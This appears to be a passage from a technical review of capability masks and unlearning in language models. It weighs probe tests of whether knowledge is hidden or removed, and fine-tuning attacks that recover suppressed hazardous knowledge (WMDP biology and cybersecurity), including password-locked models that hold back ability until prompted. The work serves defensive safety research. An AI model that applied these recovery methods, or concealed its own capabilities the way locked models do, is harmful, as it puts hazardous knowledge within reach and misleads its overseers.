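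A leaked key does more lasting damage than a stolen login. Everyone with the same level of access uses the same key, a list of swaps, so the developer cannot cancel it for one person or tell who leaked it. An authorised user could also publish the rearranged weights, which work without a key. The developer can train and release a new model with a new key, but the old key will still unlock every copy of the old model that people have already downloaded.

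## Tests of whether a masked capability is hidden or absent

A model can retain all its knowledge of a subject and still score no better than guessing on it. Suppose a server lets the model process a multiple-choice question as usual, then randomly shuffles the scores for A, B, C and D before picking the highest. The top score is now equally likely to land on each letter, so accuracy falls to 25%. The shuffle happens after the last layer, so it doesn't change any hidden states. If the server always used the same shuffle, a user could work it out from a few questions with known answers and then reverse it.

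A mask that lowers accuracy may have removed the knowledge from the model's computation, or only kept it from affecting the answer. In the second case, a different prompt or question format might elicit it. Probes can help tell the two cases apart because they read the hidden states directly.

### The masking gap

Vanagas and colleagues measure how far a mask lowers two accuracies: that of the model's answers, and that of a probe trained to pick the correct option from the hidden states. The masking gap is the difference:

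masking gap = fall in answer accuracy − fall in probe accuracy

Suppose a mask lowers answer accuracy from 65% to 45%. If probe accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, the gap between the two drops is zero, and the hidden states have lost as much as the answers. If probe accuracy stays at 60%, the gap is 20 points, and the mask works like an output filter that withholds answers the model has already computed.

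The formal definition compares levels of accuracy instead of drops in accuracy. It subtracts the accuracy of the model's answers from that of the best probe in a chosen class. If the class includes the model's own last step, which turns the final hidden state into letter scores, the best probe is always at least as accurate as the model. A best probe at chance therefore guarantees answers at chance, but the shuffle shows that answers can be at chance when the best probe is not. Comparing drops allows for the fact that a probe trained on a few hundred questions may be much less accurate than the best one and start below the model's own accuracy.

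### Probes on the rank-limited models

Vanagas and colleagues tested their three rank-limiting masks for Qwen3-1.7B by training a linear probe on the final hidden state at the position where the model gives its answer. They trained the probe on the half of the questions they had used to search for the masks, then scored it once on the held-out half.

Two controls set the ends of the scale. Probes trained on shuffled labels show how well a probe can do by memorising. The unmasked model with its answer letters permuted shows the gap that a pure filter would produce. The table gives each mask's gap as a share of the pure filter's gap.

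| Mask | Search half | Held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 11% | 13% |
| Chemistry | 53% | 7% |
| Cybersecurity | 15% | −5% |

The large chemistry gap on the search half did not recur on new questions. A linear probe has thousands of weights, and the search half had only about 204 chemistry questions, so the probe could partly memorise their answers and appear to read knowledge that the mask had removed. The three held-out gaps are small, and Vanagas and colleagues conclude that their masks remove knowledge rather than hide it. Only one of the 13 masks they examined clearly hid knowledge on held-out questions. It reached 52% of the filter's gap but raised perplexity by 26%, above their 10% limit.

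The percentages make a weak mask look better than it is, because the filter ruins the model's score while these masks barely lowered it. On held-out biology questions, the unmasked model scored 40 points above guessing, so the filter's gap is presumably at least 40 points. The biology mask lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points. Even if all of that drop came from hiding the capability and none from removing it, the mask's gap would be less than 10% of the filter's. The measured figure is higher, at 13%, which implies that the biology probe lost no accuracy.

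The chemistry results fit the conclusion better. The model's answer accuracy fell by 5.3 points, and 7% of the filter's gap is probably about 2 points, so the probe must have lost some accuracy too. But the probe was weak even on the unmasked model, where it scored 34.3% compared with 47.8% for the model's own answers, and it failed the study's requirement for a usable probe. A stronger probe might have found more knowledge under the mask. The cybersecurity mask suppressed nothing on held-out questions, so there was no loss to classify as hidden or absent. The evidence for removal therefore comes mainly from chemistry, where the probe is least reliable.

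When Vanagas and colleagues trained a probe at every block of the model, they found that the knowledge passed through all the limited matrices and was still readable at the final layer. This is unsurprising, since the model with the biology mask still answered most held-out biology questions correctly, so its final hidden state had to contain those answers. The probe result seems to contradict the earlier conclusion, but the two are compatible if "remove" refers only to the few points of accuracy that the masks took away. Neither result supports the broader claim that the masked model no longer has the knowledge.

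### A test that needed no hidden states

Vanagas and colleagues hoped that someone with only query access, who cannot train a probe on the hidden states, could combine masks instead. They predicted that knowledge a mask had removed would stay suppressed when they added a second mask, while knowledge it had only hidden would tend to reappear. The masks that stopped suppressing knowledge when combined should then be the ones with large masking gaps. They recorded this prediction before looking at the held-out questions.

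The prediction held well on the search half, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 13 masks. On the held-out half, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily have arisen by chance. Both quantities were unreliable on the search half because the researchers had used those questions to train the probes and choose the masks. Vanagas and colleagues report the detector as a failure.

### Withholding an answer and losing the ability

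In a separate experiment, Rauba and colleagues compared rank limits with an instruction to withhold the answer. They trained Pythia-1B on the bracket task at many ranks, then gave it either a normal prompt or one that told it to refuse and write a poem about the moon. At each rank, they trained a new linear probe and tested whether it could read the right answer from the final layer while the model followed the refusal prompt.

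At rank 512 and above, out of a maximum of 2,048, the instruction pushed the model's accuracy close to chance, but the probe was almost as accurate as the model with a normal prompt, so the model had computed the answer but not output it. At rank 64 and below, both the probe and the model with a normal prompt fell close to chance. Rauba and colleagues take this as evidence that low rank removes the ability itself.

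The contrast between the two ranks is informative because the same kind of probe found the answer at only one of them. However, the experiment lowered the rank throughout the adapted model and used a single synthetic task. Such a severe limit weakens the model generally, so the result doesn't show that a selective mask, which must leave other subjects intact, would remove its target as thoroughly. Rauba and colleagues warn that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning may recover suppressed capabilities.

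### Putting the original features back

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can still use suppressed information, rather than whether a probe can read it, by restoring part of the original hidden state and checking whether the behaviour returned. They fine-tuned an image classifier on two sets of ten classes, then applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one class from each set, birds in the first and petrol pumps in the second.

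They first trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers and chose 20 or 40 features that were active on most images of the target class and on few others. Deleting these features from the original model lowered its accuracy on the target class by 83 to 99 points and barely affected the other classes, so the features were specific. For the test, they ran the same image through the original and the unlearned model and changed each chosen feature to

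z' = z_u + 10(z_o − z_u)

where z_u is the feature's strength in the unlearned model and z_o its strength in the original. The remaining layers of the unlearned model then classified the image.

Most of the unlearning methods had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero or nearly zero. After the edit, eight of the 12 methods gave more than 80% accuracy on both classes at one or more of the three layers tested. One of the eight was retraining without the forgotten class, which scored up to 99.6% on birds. That retraining started from a model pretrained on a large general image collection, and Jang and colleagues suggest that the features survived from that pretraining. EU-K, which resets layers of the network, stayed at 0% throughout. Jang and colleagues conclude that most unlearning suppresses a class without deleting it.

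The formula allows a different reading. Where the unlearned model computes a feature exactly as before, z_o and z_u are equal and the edit changes nothing. Where the two models differ, the edit supplies information from the original model. A high score therefore shows that the later layers still turn bird features into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned model would have produced those features itself. The zero for EU-K is ambiguous for a similar reason. If the reset layers come after the edited one, the earlier layers may still compute bird features as well as before, and the test would not detect them.

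The multiplier of 10 adds to the uncertainty. For a feature with strength 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one, the edit gives 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 15.5, nearly eight times the original strength. Jang and colleagues report accuracy after the edit only for images of the forgotten class, so it is unclear from their results whether an equally strong edit would make the model call a dog a bird. They also caution that sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights.

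### Exact limits when features overlap

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, ran the missing kind of control in a model small enough to trace completely. The model compresses 16 input features, each present in about a tenth of the inputs, into a four-dimensional hidden state and then reconstructs them. The researchers tried to suppress one feature, B, while keeping another, A.

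In many of their models, A and B point in exactly opposite directions, so any linear edit that deletes B from the hidden state deletes A as well. For directions that overlap only partly, a linear mask can delete B and leave A unchanged, but at a price. If ρ is the dot product of the two unit vectors, some states must grow by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

The factor is 1.25 for ρ = 0.6, 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. The earlier mask that removed hazardous virology and protected ordinary biology had ρ = 0.6. It meets this limit exactly, because it turns the state (0, 1), of length 1, into (0.75, 1), of length 1.25. The closer the directions are, the more the mask magnifies noise and unrelated features.

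Opposite directions are not always rare. When Samanta and colleagues let training choose the directions for A and B, the two directions ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs if A and B occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 if A and B never occurred together.

A nonlinear output can suppress feature B without harming feature A. The model's last step adds a constant (the bias) to each feature's score and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose the score for B is 0.5 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With a bias of −0.7, the output is zero in both cases, so B seems to be gone. With a bias of −0.2, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so the output again shows whether B is present.

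This is roughly what happened when the researchers trained only the output step to suppress B. Detection of B, scored from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), fell to 0.505. Restoring the single bias to its value before the suppression raised the score to 0.815. At a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the model then detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. No output step could have recovered all of the loss, because opposite features cancel. An input with A at 0.3 gives the same hidden state as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

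Samanta and colleagues also tried ignoring the sign of the suppressed score. This made the output for B much larger on inputs that contained B, which looked like recovery, but the output was even larger on inputs that contained only A. The detection score was 0.159, far worse than chance. A test that uses only inputs containing the target, as Jang and colleagues' did, cannot distinguish a recovered detector from one that responds to every input.

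### A linear probe at chance and a better probe above it

The results changed when training could also alter how the model computes its hidden state. The length of B's contribution to the hidden state shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Although the linear probe no longer detected B, a probe built from decision trees, which can combine many cut-offs, still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before the suppression.

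The shrinkage did not depend on training the model to suppress B. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, B's contribution shrank almost as far. In their analysis, the loss on the other outputs is

L = L₀ + (σ²/n)·vᵀHv

where v is B's contribution to the hidden state, σ² is how much B varies, n is the number of outputs, and H describes how strongly the other outputs respond to v. B is independent of the other features and cannot help to predict them, so it only disturbs their outputs. Training can lower the loss by shrinking the parts of v that cause the disturbance, while parts that the other outputs ignore stay as they are. The formula holds exactly only if the rest of the model stays fixed, but it explains how training to retain other abilities can weaken a suppressed one.

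Noise easily disrupted what remained of B. When the researchers added noise equal to 10% of the hidden state's original typical size, the tree probe's score fell from 0.722 to 0.502. Before the suppression, the same noise had lowered it only from 0.931 to 0.915. The information was still present, but perhaps too faint for a noisier system to use.

A mask over frozen weights is more like the first experiment than the second, because the layers that compute the suppressed knowledge are never trained to stop computing it. This is only an analogy, since Samanta and colleagues used synthetic inputs with known features and do not claim that language models behave the same way.

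### Behaviour that returns outside the suppressed features

A mask on sparse features in a language model can also leave part of the targeted capability in place. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that suppressed answers and behaviours could return while the clamped features stayed at or near their clamped values. In their refusal experiment, the recovery came mainly from the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which feature masks normally leave unchanged. The results show that a probe or monitor restricted to the clamped features can indicate successful suppression when the capability is still available. However, the diagnostic used full access to the model's internals, so it doesn't show that a customer could recover the capability with prompts. Cui and colleagues distinguish a feature that influences a behaviour from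 one through which the behaviour has to pass.

### What a negative probe result establishes

A probe that scores at chance on the masked model is informative if the same kind of probe, trained on enough examples and tested on new questions, did well on the unmasked model. The result then shows that the mask has removed what this kind of probe could read at the layer and position tested. This is useful evidence when an adversary can only query the model, because prompts can elicit only what the masked model computes.

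The number of questions limits how little remaining capability the test can detect. On 204 four-option questions, a probe with no information would score 25% on average, but chance alone could move the result by about 6 points either way. Vanagas and colleagues' chemistry mask lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, which is less than that.

A negative result from one kind of probe does not rule out a positive result from another kind, as the decision trees showed, or from a different layer or way of asking. A probe that looks for the letter of the correct multiple-choice answer may miss knowledge the model would need to write out a laboratory protocol over many steps. Average scores can also hide a few questions on which the model keeps dangerous knowledge.

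No probe of a masked model's hidden states can show that the capability is absent from its weights, where most masks deliberately leave it.

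## Whether fine-tuning recovers a suppressed capability

An adversary can try to recover a masked capability by training the model a little more. Whether this is necessary and how likely it is to work depend on what the adversary has.

If a mask is only an extra step in the serving code, someone with the unmasked weights can skip it and doesn't need to fine-tune. They can also remove a rank limit, because the pieces above the limit are still in the file, and turn on modules or private experts that the developer has only switched off. El Feghali and colleagues designed their keyed arrangement for this adversary.

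The adversary's task is harder if the developer folds a projection into the weight matrices, or deletes a module, before releasing the model, because the adversary then has to restore what is missing by training. Most fine-tuning experiments test this kind of adversary, but they usually start from an unlearned model. None of the studies below fine-tuned a model with a folded projection.

Other adversaries can access the model only through a fine-tuning service. They upload training text, and the provider trains a copy of the model on it and lets them query that copy. The mask stays on during both training and querying. None of the studies below tests this arrangement.

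### Why a folded mask can be cheap to undo

Folding the projection for a unit vector v into a matrix W gives

W' = W − v(vᵀW)

The mask has removed v(vᵀW) from W. This is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, but the column v and the row vᵀW have only 4,096 each, so 8,192 numbers are enough to restore W exactly. A low-rank adapter of rank one has the same form, so even the smallest possible adapter could represent the part removed from W.

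The adversary still has to find the values that the mask removed. Suppose W has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and v is (1, 0). Then W' has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 3), and any other first row would have produced the same W'. In general vᵀW' = 0, so the adversary can't infer the missing row from the masked matrix and has to learn it from the training data.

A small amount of data may be enough, because the rest of the model is intact. Earlier layers still compute the input to W, and later layers still respond to the direction v. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, a training step changes that output along v in proportion to v·g, which is usually nonzero if later layers use v. The first step can therefore start to rebuild the connection. Training also doesn't have to find the original row, since any values that restore the behaviour will do.

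The size of an exact repair grows with the number of deleted directions. Repairing ten directions takes 81,920 numbers for the same matrix. If a developer published only half the pieces of a rank-limited matrix, the missing half would take 2,048 × 8,192 numbers, or 16.8 million, as many as the whole matrix. These counts make a single folded direction look like the most fragile design, but they don't predict how much training an attack needs, because an adversary might recover most of a capability without an exact repair.

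### Recovery and new learning

If a masked model improves at virology after training on virology papers, it may have recovered suppressed knowledge or learned from the papers. To separate the two, researchers can give the same training to a control model that never had the knowledge. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 30% to 55% in the masked model and from 30% to 50% in the control. Most of the masked model's improvement is then new learning, and only about five points can be attributed to knowledge that the mask had suppressed.

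The best control is a model whose developers filtered the subject out of its training data. Such models are expensive to train, so most studies instead test on facts the model could not have learned from the fine-tuning data, or fine-tune on too little data, or data too unrelated to the subject, to teach the capability.

Whether fine-tuning recovers a suppressed capability or teaches it anew matters for judging a mask, because no mask can prevent people from learning what is in public papers. For someone worried about misuse, though, the total effort and money needed to get a capable model matter more than where the capability came from.

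### Password locks

The early evidence was discouraging. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* started from models that imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. The tasks included 3,837 programming problems and 12,500 mathematics problems. The study set aside 30% of the problems for trying to recover the hidden ability without the password, and another 20% for testing.

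For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On MMLU, where an answer is a single letter, recovery took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest that a full solution gives the model more to learn from than a letter and is harder to memorise. A model cannot learn to program from one solved problem, so the fine-tuning recovered an ability it already had.

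Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one easily recognised group of problems also restored performance on other groups, including some locked with a different password. An adversary therefore doesn't need examples of the exact task the developer locked.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model surpassed Llama 7B but did not recover all of its hidden ability. Even without good demonstrations, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, often recovered most of the ability. It needed a starting model that sometimes did reasonably well and a reliable way to score attempts, which for a dangerous capability might require a laboratory.

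These locks were added by light fine-tuning that left the underlying ability intact, and more fine-tuning removed them. Unlearning is meant to remove the ability itself.

### Training on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether unlearning removes information from the weights or only makes it harder to reach. In the example they use to define removal, if a method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights after unlearning should not differ predictably from those of a model that had learned 1949 instead. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero.

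Nobody can measure directly whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into five groups of 157. The developer applies unlearning to all five groups. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on four of them, 628 facts in total, and tests it on the fifth. Because the four groups contain no information about the fifth, a high score means that the fifth group's facts were still in the weights.

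They tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. RMU disturbs the model's hidden states on hazardous text and preserves them on other text. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The last method trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger chose settings that cost at most 5% of the original accuracy on retained material, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy of the original model after the same training

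For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. The tests covered historical dates, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, the fine-tuning attack still recovered much of the forgotten knowledge.

Low recovery rates need careful interpretation because guessing alone produces a rate well above zero. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, an unlearned model that only guesses will score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. With the same original model, a recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of about 70%.

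The results differed for facts the model had learned more recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays, unlearned them, and ran the same attack. Recovery remained high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. As a control, they attacked a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easier to reverse. A developer who tests a method on newly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it would suppress knowledge from pretraining.

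One of their stress tests closely resembles a capability mask. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers, so the knowledge was certainly still there, and trained only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and was 82% on the others. The attack quickly raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 83%. A mask over frozen weights also leaves the knowledge in place and suppresses it afterwards, so folding one into the later layers may provide little protection. However, the experiment suppressed invented facts through training, not with a projection.

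Deeb and Roger also note that probes do poorly on RMU models even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. A probe that performs at chance is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

The attack only works with facts where knowing some doesn't help a model guess the others. It therefore can't test a skill such as programming, where practising some problems helps with the rest. If the attack fails to recover the facts, that also doesn't prove they were removed. A method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case training on some facts might not release the others.

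### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on text unrelated to the suppressed subject is an even clearer test of recovery, because such text cannot teach the subject. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested the unlearning methods RMU and LLMU on WMDP and a new set of biology questions. Training on unrelated data, which did not need to be scientific, almost completely restored the original performance.

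Some of the apparent forgetting disappeared without any training. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, or rephrasing the question, could increase accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy can only rise that much if it starts below 10%. Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so a score below 10% on such a test would mean the model was avoiding correct answers or had stopped giving valid ones.

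### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by how much damage it does and whether it lasts. They call forgetting catastrophic if performance collapses on both the retain set and the forget set, and reversible if brief fine-tuning nearly restores the original performance on the forget set. Anyone with suitable data can reverse forgetting in this sense, without an operator's switch. Reversible forgetting is therefore a failure for access control, because unauthorised users can also restore the capability.

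In the longest tests, Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, received 100 removal requests one after another. The table shows results for gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly. The settings differ only in the size of each training step. "Shift" is the average distance that the model's typical hidden states moved, measured before relearning. Relearning used the forget set itself.

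| Setting | Shift | Forget set: original → unlearned → relearned | Retain set: original → unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 9.6 | 78.9 → 16.8 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 14.4 → 65.2 |
| Medium | 11.5 | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Strong | 133.2 | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |

After unlearning, all three models were nearly useless, and their accuracy gave little sign that two would recover fully. But the hidden states had moved more than ten times as far in the model that did not recover as in the two that did. Xu and colleagues conclude that a small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving its internal representations mostly intact.

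Ideally, a model would forget irreversibly without catastrophic damage. Xu and colleagues did not find this in their main experiments, where fine-tuning on as little as 10% of the forget set could restore performance. They came closer with a method that updates only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. A milder setting lowered accuracy to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised it to 46.9%.

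They call this case "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because the fine-tuning data excluded the forget set, the most effective material in their other tests. The unlearning also lowered the retain-set score by 10 to 14 points, a large loss for a method that is supposed to be targeted. Still, fine-tuning on unrelated text had little effect here, whereas Doshi and Stickland found almost complete recovery, so resistance to this kind of fine-tuning evidently varies with the unlearning method.

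Training and testing on the same forget set also makes it hard to separate recovery from new learning. Several relearned models scored higher than the original, up to 83.8% compared with 78.9%. Xu and colleagues think unlearning may have made the relevant features easier to strengthen, but the higher scores may also simply reflect the extra training on the test material. Brief training on the same data did almost nothing for the badly damaged model, which suggests that the other models' recovery relied on something they had retained.

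### Several layers of suppression

Training on some suppressed facts can release others. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens because ordinary unlearning creates one shared inhibitor that suppresses the whole forget set. Fine-tuning on any part of the set then disables the inhibitor and restores everything. This explanation would also apply to a projection along one direction, which is a shared mechanism of the same kind.

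Their remedy is to create several inhibitors. The developer divides the forget set into parts A, B and C and unlearns in three stages:

1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while training it to keep C.
3. Unlearn A, B and C.

The first stage has to produce an inhibitor that affects only A, because the model must still perform well on B and C. Later stages can add inhibitors that cover more. If an adversary then fine-tunes the model on B, the fine-tuning should disable every inhibitor that affects B but leave the one for A in place, so facts in A should stay suppressed even though facts in C may return.

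In a toy task with two parts, A and B, a small classifier learned to recognise clusters of points, then unlearned them. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A from 0.02 to 0.93. After layered unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A only to 0.30. Layering didn't help in the other direction. Relearning A restored accuracy on B to 0.96 with layering and 0.93 without it.

Qian and colleagues found a similar one-way barrier when they combined layering with RMU on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on later parts of the data recovered less of the earlier parts than the reverse. An adversary with material from the first part can still recover much of the rest, and a developer can't control which virology papers an adversary has.

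Fine-tuning also recovered more accuracy when it used ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions. The difference averaged 5% after plain RMU, and was 10% after layered RMU when the adversary trained the model on later parts and tested it on earlier ones. Multiple-choice attacks had therefore made layering look more robust than it was. The experiment still supports the idea that suppression is easier to undo when it depends on one shared mechanism.

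### Fine-tuning the newer designs

Three designs from 2026 are meant to avoid the weaknesses of ordinary unlearning. GRAM confines knowledge of a subject to a module that the developer can delete, Tiered Language Models hide it behind a secret rearrangement of the weights, and gradient sealing is meant to block later learning. The table compares fine-tuning attacks on them.

| Design | Fine-tuning data | Result | Control without the knowledge |
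|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM with modules off | 512 passages, about 0.5 million tokens | Close to the control | Model trained on filtered data |
| Unlearning, in the GRAM study | Same | Suppression mostly reversed | Same |
| Tiered model without the key | 200 biographies, up to 100 passes | 0% of 200 other biographies | Also 0% |
| Gradient sealing, hazardous biology | 125 updates of 16 examples each | 34.1% accuracy, compared with 65.4% without a defence | None |

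The percentages are not comparable across designs because GRAM was evaluated by prediction loss on real papers, the tiered models by exact recall of invented facts, and gradient sealing by multiple-choice questions.

Roland and colleagues have the best control, because their filtered models never saw the labelled papers on a restricted subject. Anything those models gain from the 512 passages must be new learning, apart from any help from related material in the general text. The GRAM models gained about as much, which suggests that switching off the module left little knowledge in the core for fine-tuning to recover. The researchers evaluated each model at the point in training with the lowest loss on held-out text, so the comparison assumes an adversary who stops training at a good time. The result applies to a model published without its modules.

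The full 800-million-parameter model had learned each restricted subject from about 40 million tokens, 80 times as many as the attacker had. Roland and colleagues warn that an attacker with much more data or computing power should expect partial success, even against a filtered model.

They also found that capabilities were harder to restore in larger models, but the attack became weaker relative to the original training as the models grew. If training data increase in proportion to size, a model with 50 million parameters sees roughly 2.5 million tokens on each restricted subject, and one with 5 billion sees roughly 250 million. The attack's half million tokens equal 20% of that material for the small model and 0.2% for the large one. The trend is therefore weak evidence about an adversary whose resources grow with the model. This does not affect the comparison between GRAM and filtering,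 because both models faced the same attack at each size.

### A tiered model without its key

El Feghali and colleagues applied the logic of Deeb and Roger's test to a keyed model that had memorised 400 invented biographies. They gave an attacker half of the biographies, fine-tuned all the weights of the public arrangement on that half, and tested it on the other half. They repeated this with an ordinary model and with a tiered model that had not yet learned the biographies.

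All three models memorised the attacker's half within a few passes, but none answered any question about the other half correctly, even after 100 passes. Those biographies were therefore as unavailable to this attacker as if the model had never learned them. By contrast, fine-tuning on a few examples usually opens a password lock. One likely reason for the difference is that the public arrangement never learned the biographies, so there is no inhibitor for fine-tuning to disable.

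The test favours the design in two ways. The biographies were newly taught facts, the kind that Deeb and Roger found hardest to recover. The score is also coarse because, as in the test of partial keys, it counts only exact answers. The Spanish and instruction-following versions of the model would give a broader test, but El Feghali and colleagues report extraction attacks only for the biographies.

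### Blocking the route for later learning

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) proposes Gradient-Sealed Unlearning, a method meant to make a published model resist learning a forbidden subject, whether or not it knew the subject before.

The researchers first show that suppression alone is not enough, because a model with low ability at release can still learn through fine-tuning. They took a model that had never seen 20 fictional authors and used a few facts about each to suppress the topic. They then fine-tuned the model on other facts about the same authors. With RMU as the suppression method, the model's score for reproducing those facts rose from 0.032 to 0.257.

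Their remedy uses a property of the gates in the model's MLP layers. Each gate computes a number u from the hidden state and passes it through a function called SiLU:

SiLU(u) = u·σ(u)

where σ is the sigmoid function. During training, the change in a gate's weights is proportional to the slope of SiLU at u. At u = 2 the slope is about 1.09, while at u = −8 it is about −0.002. The same example therefore changes the second gate's weights more than 400 times less. If forbidden text always produces very negative values of u in the gates that matter, fine-tuning on that text can hardly change those gates directly.

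To find these gates, the researchers briefly train a disposable copy of the model on sample text from the forbidden subject and see which values of u increase. They then discard the copy and train the original with the loss

L = L_suppress + λ_s·L_seal + λ_r·L_retain

The suppression and retain terms correspond to the forget and retain terms used to train masks. The seal term penalises each selected gate by the square of how far u exceeds a negative threshold, with no penalty below it.

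A very negative u also makes the gate's output almost zero, so sealing works partly as a mask on neurons. But the seal is not permanent, because fine-tuning can still change other weights, which changes the hidden states that reach the gate and may raise u again. In one test model, sealing lowered the average slope of the selected gates by only about 24% on forbidden text, so many of them could evidently still learn.

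Sealing gave modest protection. In one test, the defender and the attacker had different facts about the 20 authors, and the attacker's result was the highest score reached while keeping at least 90% of the model's general performance. For Llama 3.2 1B, this was 50.1% without a defence, 30.5% with the best rival method and 27.9% with sealing. For Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model compared, it was 98.5% without a defence and 98.4% with sealing. Sealing slowed this model's learning when the defender had the attacker's exact data, cutting the score after five passes from 90.9% to 45.1%, but an attacker could still reach 96.1% with other amounts of training. The models had no earlier knowledge of the authors, so the scores reflect only new learning.

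On WMDP, where the starting model did have hazardous knowledge, the attacker trained on documents that the defender had not used. After the attack, the sealed model scored 34.1% in biology and 30.2% in cybersecurity, compared with 34.8% and 32.5% for plain RMU. Sealing therefore lowered the scores by only 0.7 points in biology and 2.3 points in cybersecurity.

RMU's good result is surprising because Deeb and Roger reported recovery rates of at least 88%. However, the attacks used different data, and Deeb and Roger tried several training settings and kept the best score, while the attack on the sealed model used one fixed setting on WMDP. Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise, a defence designed to resist fine-tuning, and needed an extensive search to recover as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model. The low scores on WMDP may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to a strong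 defence.

Sealed models could still learn from harmless data. After two passes through such data, three sealed models had almost the same prediction loss as undefended ones. This matters because much of the purpose of publishing weights is to let others fine-tune them.

### Fine-tuning through a service that keeps the mask on

A provider that offers fine-tuning could apply a mask while training a customer's copy and keep it on afterwards. The customer never gets the weights and can't reach the unmasked model. Training can't simply write the deleted direction back, as it can when the mask is folded into the weights.

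Suppose the server projects the hidden state after every layer, so that h' = (I − vvᵀ)h, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h'. The gradient that reaches the earlier weights is

(I − vvᵀ)g

which has no component along v. Training therefore gives these weights no reason to write along v, and the server would delete anything they wrote there.

Fine-tuning could still restore the capability by teaching the model to carry the information along directions that the mask leaves alone. A soft gate is easier to defeat. If it multiplies a component by 0.01, training can make the component larger before it reaches the gate. An adapter that writes to the hidden state after the mask can also restore v, so the provider has to apply the mask to the adapter's output too.

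Fine-tuning a password-locked model without the password can be enough to unlock a capability, and a service could offer its users that kind of fine-tuning. In those models, however, the lock was part of the weights being trained, whereas a server would keep a projection mask fixed. The result is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish whether fine-tuning would also recover a capability behind a fixed mask.

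A provider could also screen the uploaded text for restricted subjects. Such a filter might not be enough, since Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data reversed the unlearning they studied. Whether unrelated data can also revive a capability behind a fixed mask remains untested. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a masked model and a model trained on filtered data on the same uploads, keeping the mask on throughout, and comparing how much each improves.
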